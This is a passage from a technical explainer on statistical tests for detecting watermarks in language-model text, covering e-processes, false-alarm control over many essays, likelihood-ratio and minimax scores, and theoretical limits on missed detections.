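This p-value shows only whether the text contains a marked passage. To locate it, the method looks for change points, the places where marked text begins or ends:

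1. It computes a p-value for the 20-token window around each token. These p-values are roughly uniform in unmarked text and close to zero in marked text.
2. For each possible boundary, it compares the distributions of the p-values before and after it. The boundary with the largest weighted difference is the candidate.
3. It shuffles the sequence in blocks of 20 neighbouring p-values, drawn with replacement, and measures how often chance produces an equally large difference. Blocks are necessary because neighbouring windows share tokens.
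4. It repeats the search within many shorter stretches of the text to find further boundaries.

Error control is weaker for the boundaries than for the first test. Shuffling blocks gives only an approximate null distribution, and the threshold applies to each stretch separately. When Li and colleagues ran the method on 500-token GPT-2 texts that were watermarked throughout, it reported some false boundaries. These were less common with the Gumbel-max watermark than with the inverse-transform watermark, which the detector missed in more windows.

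A detector that reports many passages can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of its reports that are wrong. *FissionGuard* (2026) does this for passages in a text that is still arriving, and *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) does it for individual tokens. A false discovery rate of 5 percent may be acceptable for highlighting text that an editor will review, but it is a much weaker guarantee than a 5 percent chance of any false report.

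### Checking a text as it grows

A platform may want to detect a watermark while a model is still writing. Repeating an ordinary test on the growing text increases the false-alarm rate. With a nominal rate of 5 percent, checking once at 100 tokens and again at 200 gives a combined rate of about 8 percent. If the detector checks after every token of an endless text, a false alarm is certain, because the standardized score of an unmarked text eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

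An e-process is a running score that avoids this problem. It starts at 1, and each new token multiplies it by a nonnegative factor whose expected value in unmarked text is at most 1, whatever tokens came before. The detector declares a watermark as soon as the score reaches 1/α.

The likelihood ratio from the ten-token example is an e-process. Each green token multiplies it by 2 and each red token by 2/3, so with γ = ¼ the expected factor in unmarked text is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 2/3 = 1. If marked tokens are green with probability ½, the ratio typically reaches one million after about 96 tokens. As in an ordinary test, the detector should count each combination of context window and token only once.

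The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one euro and plays a fair game. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α euros, which happens with probability q. The expected amount at the end is then at least q/α euros. No stopping rule can raise this expected amount above one euro in a fair game, so q is at most α. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds no matter how often the detector checks or when it stops.

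For the Gumbel-max watermark, Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, use the score

(1 − λ)^t × e^(λS),

where t is the number of tokens, S is the sum of −ln(1 − U), and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The detector only has to store the current score. If marked tokens contribute μ to S on average, the best choice is λ = 1 − 1/μ. Since μ is unknown, the detector can estimate it from earlier tokens or average the scores for several values of λ.

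A test that can be checked at any time needs stronger evidence to detect a watermark. Two tokens with U = 0.9 have a p-value of 0.056 in the ordinary test, close to the 0.05 limit. With λ = 1/3, their running score is only about 2.1, far below the 20 required at α = 0.05.

Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, compared e-processes with ordinary tests on simulated data and on text from OPT-1.3B. When they checked after every token, the false-alarm rates of the ordinary tests rose quickly, while those of the e-processes stayed within the limit. Aaronson's score often had higher power than the e-processes, but the e-process they recommend, an average of two others, had roughly comparable power and sometimes did better. At a low temperature, which makes the model's choices more predictable, many tokens in long texts carry no watermark. These tokens add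 noise to an ordinary sum, so its missed-detection rate rose slightly as the texts grew.

Luo and colleagues found the same loss of control in ordinary tests at α = 0.05, using synthetic data and two language models. Their detectors kept the false-alarm rate below the limit and ran faster than those of Su and colleagues. In their tests, a method that relies on a reference language model worked well when that model had written the text, but missed many watermarks when the reference was a smaller model from the same family.

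The threshold 1/α is often higher than necessary because Ville's inequality covers the worst case. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulate the score on unmarked data and record its highest value in each run. With 999 runs and α = 0.01, they set the threshold at the 990th smallest of these values. This method improved detection with an existing e-process for watermarks, but the tester has to fix the maximum text length in advance.

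### A million essays

Suppose a group of universities tests one million essays of 200 tokens each. With γ = 0.25 and a fairly weak watermark that makes tokens green with probability 0.4, the test detects 98 percent of marked essays at α = 1 percent and about 41 percent at α = 10⁻⁶. If a share s of the essays is watermarked, the innocent share of the flagged essays is

(1 − s)α / ((1 − s)α + s × power).

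| Share of essays watermarked | False alarms at α = 1% | Innocent share of flagged essays | False alarms at α = 10⁻⁶ | Innocent share of flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 8% | 0.9 | 0.002% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 50% | 1 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 91% | 1 | 0.2% |

At α = 1 percent, the share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common watermarked essays are. If one essay in a hundred is watermarked, half of the accused students are innocent. If one in a thousand is watermarked, about nine in ten of the accused are innocent. At α = 10⁻⁶, nearly every flag is correct in both cases, but the detector misses more than half of the watermarked essays.

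Even at a false-alarm rate α of 10⁻⁶ per essay, testing a million essays is likely to produce at least one false accusation. If 1 percent of the essays are watermarked and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one, called the family-wise error rate, is about 63 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent requires an α of about 10⁻⁸, which cuts the power to about 17 percent.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) controls the family-wise error rate for entire conferences. The researchers added 100 watermarked reviews to the 2021 and 2024 reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their test flagged none of the original reviews. For two of their three watermarks, however, the lowest family-wise error rate they could guarantee was 0.32.

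A tester who can tolerate a few false alarms can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged texts that have no watermark. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) combines false discovery rate control with e-processes and tests the method on pools of 1,000 texts, measuring how many tokens the detector has to read.

These corrections have to cover every search the detector makes. If it also tries 10,000 user keys on each essay, at a level of 10⁻⁶ per key, the false-alarm rate per essay rises back to about 1 percent. If 1 percent of the essays were watermarked, about 70 percent of the flagged essays would be unwatermarked.

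## Why the most powerful test is out of reach for text, and what replaces it

The green-token count and Aaronson's score have known false-alarm rates, but neither is the most powerful test. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio of everything the key holder can see, which is the text and all the pseudorandom values. This ratio has a simple formula for the Gumbel-max watermark, but the tester needs the model's probabilities at every step and an unedited text to use it.

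### Replaying the generation

Li and colleagues derive the ratio one position at a time. For unmarked text, as before, the joint probability of the token and the pseudorandom values ζₜ at position t is Pₜ × (probability of ζₜ), where Pₜ is the token's probability. In marked text, the next-token distribution and ζₜ leave the program only one possible token. The joint probability is therefore the probability of ζₜ if the text contains this token, and 0 if it contains another. Dividing marked by unmarked cancels the probability of ζₜ, and multiplying over all T positions gives

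likelihood ratio = 1/(P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T) if every token matches the program's choice, and 0 otherwise.

The most powerful test thus runs the model on the prompt, works out which token the program would have chosen at each position, and compares these tokens with the text. With a random key, the program would choose exactly the tokens of a given unmarked text with probability P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T, where P_t is now the model's probability for the token at position t. For 200 tokens with probability ½ each, this false-alarm probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The test would also detect every unedited marked text of this kind.

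But if someone changes one word, the likelihood ratio falls to zero, even if all the other tokens match. A green-token count would lose only the changed token and the few tokens whose context window includes it.

A tester can soften the rule by assuming an editor had, say, a 5 percent chance of replacing each token. If replacements follow the model's own probabilities, a token with probability ½ multiplies the ratio by 1.95 when it matches and by 0.05 when it doesn't. One mismatch then cancels about 4.5 matches.

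The softened rule still requires the prompt. In the earlier example, the model gave three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their pseudorandom numbers were 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, and the program chose the second. If the tester guesses the prompt slightly wrong, the model might instead give probabilities of 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05. The values of U^(1/P) would then be 0.44, 0.35 and 0.001, so the replay would pick the first token and wrongly reject the second, which the program actually chose.

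A student who hands in an essay does not hand in the prompt, so full access to the model doesn't solve the problem. A company could store all its users' conversations and search them for the prompt, but then it could compare the essay with its stored answers and would not need a watermark.

### The best weights when the probabilities are known

Fernandez and colleagues work out the best score for a tester who knows the probability p of each token in the text but scores only the token's own pseudorandom number U, the pivot.

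The Gumbel-max program picks the token with the smallest −ln(U)/P. Since these values are independent exponential variables whose rates add up to 1, the smallest follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, whichever token has it. If E is this smallest value, the chosen token has U = e^(−pE), and so

P(U ≤ r) = r^(1/p).

This is the Beta(1/p, 1) distribution, with density (1/p) × r^(1/p − 1). In unmarked text, U is uniform and has density 1. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one token is therefore

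ln(1/p) + (1/p − 1) × ln U.

The first term does not depend on the key, so Fernandez and colleagues drop it and add up (1/p − 1) × ln U. The weight 1/p − 1 is 99 for a token with p = 0.01 and 0.11 for a token with p = 0.9, so the unlikely token counts almost 900 times as much. The program picks a token with p = 0.01 only when its U is very high, typically about 0.99, but it usually picks a token with p = 0.9 even when its U is much lower.

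In experiments by Fernandez and colleagues, this score gave extremely low p-values for untouched watermarked text. After any edit, the p-values rose to at least the level of those from Aaronson's score. They explain that the model's logits depend on the whole context, so an edit also changes the probabilities the detector computes for later tokens.

The most powerful test's weights also make it sensitive to edits. If an editor inserts a token with p = 0.01 and its U is 0.5, its log-likelihood ratio is ln(100) + 99 × ln(0.5), or about −64. A watermarked token with p = ½ contributes 0.19 on average, so this one insertion cancels the evidence from about 330 such tokens. An inserted token can't lower Aaronson's score, because every token contributes at least 0, and the average contribution in unmarked text is only 1.

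The p-value is also harder to compute. For a fixed unmarked text, −ln U follows the exponential distribution with mean 1 at every position, but the score multiplies each term by a different weight. The sum no longer follows a gamma distribution, and Fernandez and colleagues find no closed formula for its p-value. They use a Chernoff bound instead. With λₜ = pₜ/(1 − pₜ), the p-value of a score s is at most

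e^(−cs) × Π λₜ/(λₜ + c), where c solves Σ 1/(λₜ + c) = −s.

The Chernoff bound keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, but it can be far above the exact p-value. For example, ten tokens with p = ½ all have weight 1, so an exact formula exists. The expected score under the watermark is −5, which has an exact p-value of 0.032, while the Chernoff bound gives 0.145. That is worse than the 0.07 calculated earlier for Aaronson's score on ten such tokens.

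The tester can avoid the bound by simulation, drawing fresh uniform numbers many times while keeping the weights fixed. This works even if the weights come from the wrong model or prompt, because they depend only on the text and not on the key. Wrong probabilities reduce the test's power but don't raise its false-alarm rate.

### Planning for the worst case

If the tester knows none of the token probabilities, no single score is best for every text. Li and colleagues therefore assume only that no token has a probability above 1 − Δ, and look for the minimax score, which performs best in the worst case this assumption allows.

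For the Gumbel-max watermark, the chosen token's U is at most r with probability Σ P(w) × r^(1/P(w)). The closer this probability is to r, the more marked text resembles unmarked text. Each term of the sum is convex in P(w), so shifting probability from a less likely token to a more likely one raises the sum towards r. The least favourable distribution therefore concentrates probability as much as Δ allows. If Δ is less than ½, it has only two tokens, with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ.

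The Neyman-Pearson lemma then gives the best score for this distribution, which is the logarithm of the density of U in marked text, since the density in unmarked text is 1. Differentiating the sum with respect to r gives

score = ln(U^(Δ/(1 − Δ)) + U^((1 − Δ)/Δ)).

For larger Δ, the least favourable distribution gives probability 1 − Δ to as many tokens as will fit and the remainder to one more token, which changes the formula. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no other function of U makes the missed-detection rate fall faster as texts get longer.

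| U of the token | Aaronson's score | Minimax, Δ = 0.1 | Minimax, Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.256 | −0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.075 | −0.007 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.319 | −0.001 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.648 | 0.314 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.689 | 0.645 |

Aaronson's score keeps growing as U approaches 1, while the minimax score levels off at ln 2 (0.693). In the worst case with two tokens, a value of U near 1 is only twice as likely in marked text as in unmarked text, no matter how close to 1 it is. With Δ = 0.01, nearly all the evidence comes from values of U above 0.9.

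The minimax score's theoretical gain over Aaronson's depends strongly on Δ. In long texts, the worst-case missed-detection rate shrinks roughly like e^(−RT), where T is the number of tokens. For Δ = 0.1, the formula gives R = 0.029 for the minimax score and 0.027 for Aaronson's, so Aaronson's needs about 9 percent more tokens to reach the same missed-detection rate. For Δ = 0.5, the values of R are 0.307 and 0.132, and Aaronson's needs 2.3 times as many tokens.

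Li and colleagues compared the scores at a false-alarm rate of 0.05. On 5,000 simulated texts in which the most likely token had a probability between 0.5 and 0.999, the minimax score missed the fewest watermarks, followed in order by Aaronson's score, a plain sum of ln U, and a count of tokens with U above 0.37. The ranking was the same for text from the language models OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, with 500 repetitions. They describe their scores as competitive with existing ones and sometimes more powerful. The experiments don't show whether the advantage persists at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, and the theory doesn't settle this for short texts.

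### How often the assumption holds

To see which values of Δ are realistic, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5-turbo twenty prompts and recorded the probability of its most likely token at 4,997 steps. The results were published in 2024, and the model is now several generations old.

| Δ | Highest probability allowed | Share of steps that met the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 88.65% |
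| 0.001 | 0.999 | 81.36% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 70.28% |

At 57 percent of the steps, the most likely token had a probability above 0.82. Above that threshold, Aaronson's score does better in the worst case than the plain sum of ln U, and below it, worse. This agrees with what Fernandez and colleagues found when they dropped the weights from their own score. The resulting sum of ln U has an exact p-value, but it detected watermarks less often than Aaronson's score.

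If only some steps meet the assumption, the guaranteed rate R is multiplied by their share of all steps, and the tester doesn't need to know which steps they are. With Δ = 0.01, about 30 percent of the ChatGPT-3.5 steps would add nothing to the guarantee. Allowing every possible distribution would reduce R to zero, because a model that is always certain of the next token can't be watermarked. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose Δ for a model whose probabilities the tester doesn't know.

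They also derive a score for the inverse-transform watermark, whose detector measures the distance between a token's place in a random order and a number U. If one token in a very large vocabulary has probability 1 − Δ and all others have tiny probabilities, the distance in marked text never exceeds 1 − Δ, while in unmarked text it can be anything up to 1. For Δ = 0.1, the distance in unmarked text exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.01, and a single such distance makes the best score minus infinity. In the limit this makes the test infinitely efficient, but it is as fragile as the replay, since a single replaced word can rule out the watermark.

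### A test that needs no Δ

Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, avoids choosing Δ. The detector uses a goodness-of-fit test, which asks whether the values of U look like independent uniform numbers. Its score for each token is

min(1/√ε, 1/√(1 − U)) − (2 − √ε), with ε = ln(1/α)/T.

Subtracting 2 − √ε makes the average score zero in unmarked text. Without the cap at 1/√ε, the score would have infinite variance in such text. The cap depends on the length of the text and the false-alarm rate. At α = 10⁻⁶, it is 3.8 for 200 tokens, which applies to every U above 0.93, and 12 for 2,000 tokens. The distribution of U in unmarked text is known, so the tester can find the threshold by simulation.

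The square root in Lattimore's score gives rare words more weight. Suppose the model always chooses between two candidates with probabilities 1 − β and β. When the program picks the unlikely one, its U is about 1 − β. For β = 0.01, Aaronson's score then adds about 4.6, while the 1/√(1 − U) in Lattimore's is about 10. Over T tokens, the unlikely picks raise Aaronson's total by roughly T × β × ln(1/β) and Lattimore's by roughly T × √β. Chance variation in both totals grows approximately with √T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of tokens needed for detection is therefore roughly proportional to 1/β² for Aaronson's score and 1/β for Lattimore's.

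Lattimore proves that the test is optimal to within logarithmic factors among tests without access to the model, if the next-token distributions are independent draws from one source that treats all tokens alike. Real text does not meet this condition, since its distributions depend on what came before. In brief trials, the test beat Aaronson's score on artificial examples like the one above but did slightly worse on language data. Lattimore suspects that the logarithmic and constant factors explain the worse result. A tester could run both tests at α/2 each, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below α.

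In text where most tokens are certain and a share β are coin tosses, the new test has no advantage either, and both tests need a number of tokens roughly proportional to 1/β². A small language model can help by identifying the nearly certain tokens so that the detector can skip them. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are uncertain, skipping the other 950 reduces the random variation in the total by a factor of about 4.5 and keeps nearly all the evidence. The required number of tokens then becomes roughly proportional to 1/β.

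The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the small model is inaccurate. The model removes tokens based only on the text, so the tester can compute a threshold for those that remain. The guarantee also holds if tokens are instead given weights between 0 and 1, which the detector could learn from data.

### The likelihood ratio for green lists

The green-list program still samples at random after boosting the green tokens, so a single red token never rules out the watermark. *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in its detector, BRWD, which computes a likelihood ratio from a model's probabilities.

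Let G be the share of the model's probability that falls on green tokens at a given step. The boost multiplies the weight of every green token by e^δ, and softmax then divides all weights by their new total, 1 + (e^δ − 1)G. Each token therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by

e^δ/(1 + (e^δ − 1)G) if it is green, and 1/(1 + (e^δ − 1)G) if it is red.

With G = ¼ and e^δ = 3, this gives the factors 2 and 2/3 from the ten-token example. In real text, G changes at every step.

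| Model's probability on green tokens | Factor for a green token | Factor for a red token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.34 |

Detectors that weight tokens by entropy give the top and bottom rows the same low weight, because the model puts nearly all its probability on one token in both. But a green token is good evidence for the watermark when a red one was much more probable. In computer code, for instance, a program might test for even numbers in an unusual way because the usual symbol was red. An entropy-based detector gives that unusual token little weight.

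Huang and colleagues prove that no test has higher power at the same false-alarm rate, but the proof assumes that unmarked text comes from the same model with the same prompt. They acknowledge that this only approximates human writing, whose true probabilities nobody knows. With γ = ¼ and e^δ = 3, when the model is nearly certain of one token and a human writer uses another, the writer's token multiplies the likelihood ratio by an average of 1.25 over all green lists. If unmarked text followed the model's probabilities, the average would be exactly 1. A human text with 20 such tokens has an average likelihood ratio of about 87, so a threshold calculated from the model may be too low for it.

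The researchers instead set their thresholds by counting false alarms on human-written samples. They tested the detector on Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP and on math word problems from GSM8K. The table shows the power for the ordinary green-list watermark at a measured false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In the rows marked "generic", the detector had a general-purpose prompt instead of the original one.

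| Task and prompt | Green-token count | Entropy weights | BRWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, original | 10.9% | 44.5% | 63.9% |
| HumanEval, generic | 9.7% | 24.6% | 29.8% |
| MBPP, original | 8.0% | 35.1% | 43.6% |
| MBPP, generic | 8.0% | 17.1% | 28.9% |
| GSM8K, original | 8.0% | 52.6% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K, generic | 7.1% | 11.6% | 27.3% |

The likelihood ratio detects far more than the plain count, but much of the gain depends on knowing the prompt. On GSM8K, the power falls from 91 to 27 percent without the prompt. An exam board knows the questions it set, so it can use the original prompt or something close to it, but someone who finds copied code on the internet usually can't. The percentages are uncertain, because a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on 500 texts means only five false alarms.

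Edits also reduce the advantage. In a separate test on MBPP, with half of the variables in each function renamed, BRWD detected 14.8 percent of the marked programs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and entropy weighting detected 15.9 percent. At a rate of 5 percent, BRWD detected 47 percent and entropy weighting 30 percent. On news text, where the model has many words to choose from, all the methods detected about 99 percent or more, so a likelihood ratio was hardly worth the extra computation.

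### A ratio that returns to zero

ChainMark, the watermark by Li-Chen and Kim, also has a detector for testers with access to the model. The key assigns each token in the vocabulary to one of S groups, arranged in a circle. At about half the positions, usually where the model is least certain, ChainMark allows only tokens from the group that follows the previous token's group. The ordinary detector counts how often the text moves one step around the circle, which should happen by chance at 1 in S positions.

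A tester who has the model can recompute the entropy and find the positions where the program enforced the rule. At those positions, each correct step multiplies the likelihood ratio by S. At all others, the factor is 1 because marked and unmarked text have the same probabilities. With five groups (S = 5), nine enforced positions are enough for a false-alarm rate below one in a million, since 5⁹ is about 1.95 million.

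But an incorrect step at an enforced position is impossible in untouched marked text, so its factor is 0. This is the same problem that the replay had. Without the prompt, the tester may also mistake a free position for an enforced one. The text takes an incorrect step there with probability 4/5, which makes the ratio zero even though nobody has edited anything. Li-Chen and Kim prove that their test is asymptotically the most powerful for weak signals, under an approximation that treats the steps as independent.

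The main comparison with other watermarks used the ordinary count, which needs neither the model nor the prompt. Its false-alarm rate on 3,000 unmarked texts was 2.1 percent instead of the intended 1 percent, because natural text is not spread evenly across the groups under a fixed key. Estimating the mean and standard deviation of the score from sample texts reduced the rate to 1.2 percent.

### Choosing among several drafts

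*WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) introduces a watermark for which the tester can specify both hypotheses without knowing the model's probabilities. The model writes several drafts using its unmodified next-token distributions. The program then computes a p-value for each draft with the secret key and outputs the draft with the lowest p-value.

In unmarked text the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The lowest of n independent uniform numbers exceeds x with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Marked text therefore has a p-value with density n(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, whatever its language, length or entropy, and a test with false-alarm rate α has power

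1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With n = 15 and α = 10⁻⁶, the power is 0.000015. Raising it to 0.96 would require more than three million drafts of the whole text.

The program therefore works in chunks. For each chunk, it writes n drafts that continue the text so far and keeps the one with the lowest p-value. A chunk with p-value p multiplies the likelihood ratio by n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma the best statistic for N chunks is the sum of −ln(1 − p) over the chunks. The detector declares a watermark if this sum is small enough.

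In unmarked text, this sum follows the Gamma(N, 1) distribution, just as Aaronson's score for N tokens does. In marked text, each term is exponential with mean 1/n, because −ln(1 − p) exceeds x with probability e^(−nx). If F is the cumulative distribution function of Gamma(N, 1), the threshold is F⁻¹(α) and

power = F(n × F⁻¹(α)).

For nine chunks with 15 drafts each and α = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 0.99 and the power is 96 percent. Generating a text of 512 tokens then takes as much computing as generating 15 ordinary texts. This test is a complete Neyman-Pearson test of the kind that Cogranne and colleagues could derive only for pictures with known statistical properties.

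The likelihood-ratio test is fragile because one chunk can outweigh strong evidence from another. With 15 drafts, a chunk with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by 13, but a chunk with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by less than 0.001. If someone inserts a few words, the detector also can no longer locate the start of each chunk. Giboulot and Furon therefore recommend a simpler score that ignores the chunks. The key assigns each token a standard normal number, and the detector adds these numbers over the whole text. In the example with nine chunks, their approximate formula gives this score a power of about 80 percent on unedited text.

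### Are the drafts independent?

The formulas assume two kinds of independence. One, needed to control false alarms, is that the numbers the key gives to the tokens of an unmarked text are independent. Giboulot and Furon ensure this by skipping repeats of the same context window and token during both generation and detection, whereas Fernandez and colleagues skip them only during detection. When Giboulot and Furon tested their rule on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten keys, the measured false-alarm rates matched the theory for every window size.

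The power formula also assumes that the n drafts of a chunk have independent p-values, which is often untrue. If a user asks "Who are you?", many drafts will begin with "I am", and the key assigns the same numbers to identical passages. The problem is worse at the start of a chunk, because the context window reaches back into the previous chunk, which is the same for all drafts.

Duplicate drafts reduce the test's power. In the example with nine chunks, the power falls from 96 to about 65 percent if only ten of the 15 drafts for each chunk are different, and to 6 percent if only five are. If the question has only one likely answer and all drafts are the same, the p-value is uniform again and the power equals α. The model's entropy no longer appears in the formula, but it still affects the power because it determines how many different drafts the program can choose from.

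To get more variety, Giboulot and Furon generate the first b tokens of each chunk by beam search, which returns n different beginnings. They measured the effect on 296 texts of 256 tokens from three writing tasks. The scores of marked texts deviated from the theoretical distribution, but less so as b approached 1. Even b = 6 gave a much better match than no beam search.

A small b makes the drafts diverge early, so with many drafts the search has to include unlikely words, which makes the writing worse. The researchers use b = 4 where a small loss of quality is acceptable and b = 6 otherwise. The false-alarm rate stays at α in both cases because the search plays no part in producing unmarked text.

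## The fewest missed detections a fixed false-alarm rate allows

WaterMax reaches high power at a very low false-alarm rate because its designers chose the watermark and the test together. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the lowest missed-detection rate that any watermark and detector can achieve together when the false-alarm rate must be at most α for every possible unmarked text. This minimum is high for a question with one likely answer and practically zero for most long texts, but the rates measured for actual detectors are often far higher.

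### A limit that holds for every unmarked text

In this setup, the program that writes the text and the detector share a random sequence, which in practice comes from the secret key. The program may use the sequence in any way to choose its words. Unmarked text, whoever wrote it, is independent of the sequence. The false-alarm rate must stay at or below α for every distribution that unmarked text could have.

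The worst case is an author who always writes the same text. For any other author, the false-alarm rate is an average over the texts they might write, and an average can't exceed its largest value. Limiting the false-alarm rate to α for every author therefore means that the detector may flag any given text for at most a share α of all keys, a condition Gloaguen and colleagues call soundness over the key.

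The Neyman-Pearson lemma doesn't supply the best test here, because it needs one fully specified probability distribution for each hypothesis. Unmarked text can come from anyone, so it has no single known distribution, and the designer is still choosing the distribution of marked text.

A detector can fail badly if it assumes that unmarked text follows the model's own distribution, as the likelihood-ratio detector for green lists did. Suppose a set of texts has a total probability of 0.01 under the model. A detector that flags these texts whatever the key has a false-alarm rate of 0.01 if people write exactly as the model does. But it always flags a person who writes one of them.

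### The bound and its proof

Let Q(x) be the probability that the model writes the text x in reply to a given prompt. For any distortion-free watermark, He and colleagues prove that

missed-detection rate ≥ Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0), summed over all texts x.

This is the earlier limit for M messages with M = 1, and the argument is the same. The program writes x with probability Q(x), and the detector flags x for at most a fraction α of the keys. The power is therefore at most Σ min(Q(x), α), and subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

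### A predictable answer and a long text

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris." with probability 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over many other phrasings, each with probability below 0.01. Many people write "Paris." without a chatbot, so with α = 0.01 the detector may flag this answer for at most one key in a hundred. The answer alone adds 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89 to the bound, so even the best watermark misses at least 89 percent of the replies. Nearly all the remaining power comes from the other phrasings.

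Longer texts allow much higher power. Suppose each token is a choice between two equally likely options, so the entropy is one bit per token. Each text of T tokens then has probability 2^(−T), and the highest possible power is the smaller of 1 and 2^T × α. For α = 10⁻⁶, this limit doubles with each added token until it reaches 1 at 20 tokens.

| Tokens | Probability of each text | Highest possible power |
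|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3% |
| 18 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 26% |
| 19 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 52% |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |

With 200 such tokens, the bound is zero at any false-alarm rate a tester would consider. Uneven choices make little difference. If each step has three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.77, 0.115 and 0.115, the entropy is still about one bit, and the most likely text of 200 tokens has a probability of 2 × 10⁻²³. At α = 10⁻⁶, the bound is zero for texts of 53 tokens or more.

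The bound depends on the probabilities of individual texts, however, so high average entropy does not guarantee few missed detections. Suppose a model responds to a request with the same one-sentence refusal 10 percent of the time and with a varied essay otherwise. The average entropy may still be one bit per token or more, but the detector for any distortion-free watermark will miss almost all the refusals, or about 10 percent of all replies.

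### How distortion lowers the bound

A designer who accepts some change in the model's output can detect more watermarked text. Haiyun He and colleagues measure this change by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the original and watermarked probabilities of any set of texts. The designer can move probability from texts whose probability is above α to texts whose probability is below it, and all the moved probability becomes detectable. The lower bound on the missed-detection rate therefore falls by ε, until it reaches zero or the rarer texts have no more room below α.

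In the Paris example, setting ε = 0.1 lowers the minimum missed-detection rate from 89 to 79 percent, but the model then gives its usual answer 80 percent of the time instead of 90. Detecting every reply would mean reducing that to 1 percent, which would make the model useless for factual questions.

### Detectors that reach the bound

He et al. use a small example to show how to reach the bound. A model writes a, b or c with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the false-alarm rate α is 1/4. The program and the detector share a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

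| Shared number | The program writes | The detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | a | a only |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | b | b only |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | c | c only |
| 2/3 to 1 | a with probability 3/4, b with probability 1/4 | nothing |

Averaged over the shared number, the program writes each text with the model's original probability. The detector finds the watermark whenever the number is below 2/3, so it misses 1/3 of watermarked texts, which equals the bound. Writing a or b without the key triggers a false alarm with probability 1/4, and writing c triggers one with probability 1/6. The last row limits these false alarms, because without it the detector would flag a for half of all keys.

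The same construction works for any model if the shared randomness is continuous. If it is discrete, the detector may have to use additional randomness of its own, and even then it can't always reach the bound. In both cases, the detector needs the model's probabilities to build the table.

If the designer also chooses the distribution of the shared randomness, the detector's rule doesn't have to depend on the model, though the bound is no lower. The detector uses a fixed list that assigns one text or none to each shared value, and it flags a text only if it exactly matches the one listed for the shared value. The distribution of the shared values does depend on the model, because it has to follow the model's probabilities for the texts, capped at α. If the values were drawn uniformly from all possible texts, the detector would miss almost every watermarked text, because a vocabulary of 32,000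 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰¹ texts of 200 tokens.

For whole texts, He and colleagues describe these constructions as existence results. Nobody can build a table with 10⁹⁰¹ rows, and a language model generates text one token at a time. An earlier paper, *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024), applies the optimal rule to each token separately and adds up the scores. Its algorithm, DAWA, uses a second language model to approximate the probabilities. In tests with Llama2-13B and Mistral-8×7B, DAWA had a higher detection rate than the watermarks it was compared with, including at extremely low false-alarm rates. However, a rule that is optimal for each token doesn't guarantee an optimal test for the whole text.

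### The uniformly most powerful watermark

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had already derived the same minimum in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, and called a watermark that reaches it uniformly most powerful. In their version, the key determines both the text and a list of texts that the detector will flag. If the program writes a text x with Q(x) ≤ α, the list contains only x. If Q(x) is larger, the list contains x with probability α/Q(x) and is otherwise empty.

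This detector essentially replays the generation, as described earlier, but caps the false-alarm rate of common texts. It needs the model and the prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest using it on training datasets that store each answer with its question, to find out whether a particular model wrote the answers.

A detector can miss more watermarked texts if its list may not depend on the model. The best choice in the worst case is a random list that contains a share α of all possible texts. Suppose α is 0.01 and the model chooses among 100 replies with probability 0.01 each. The most powerful watermark, whose list can depend on the model, misses none of them. But a random list contains none of the 100 replies with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and then the program cannot write a reply that the detector would flag. In the limit of small α, the increase in the missed-detection rate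 is at most 1/e.

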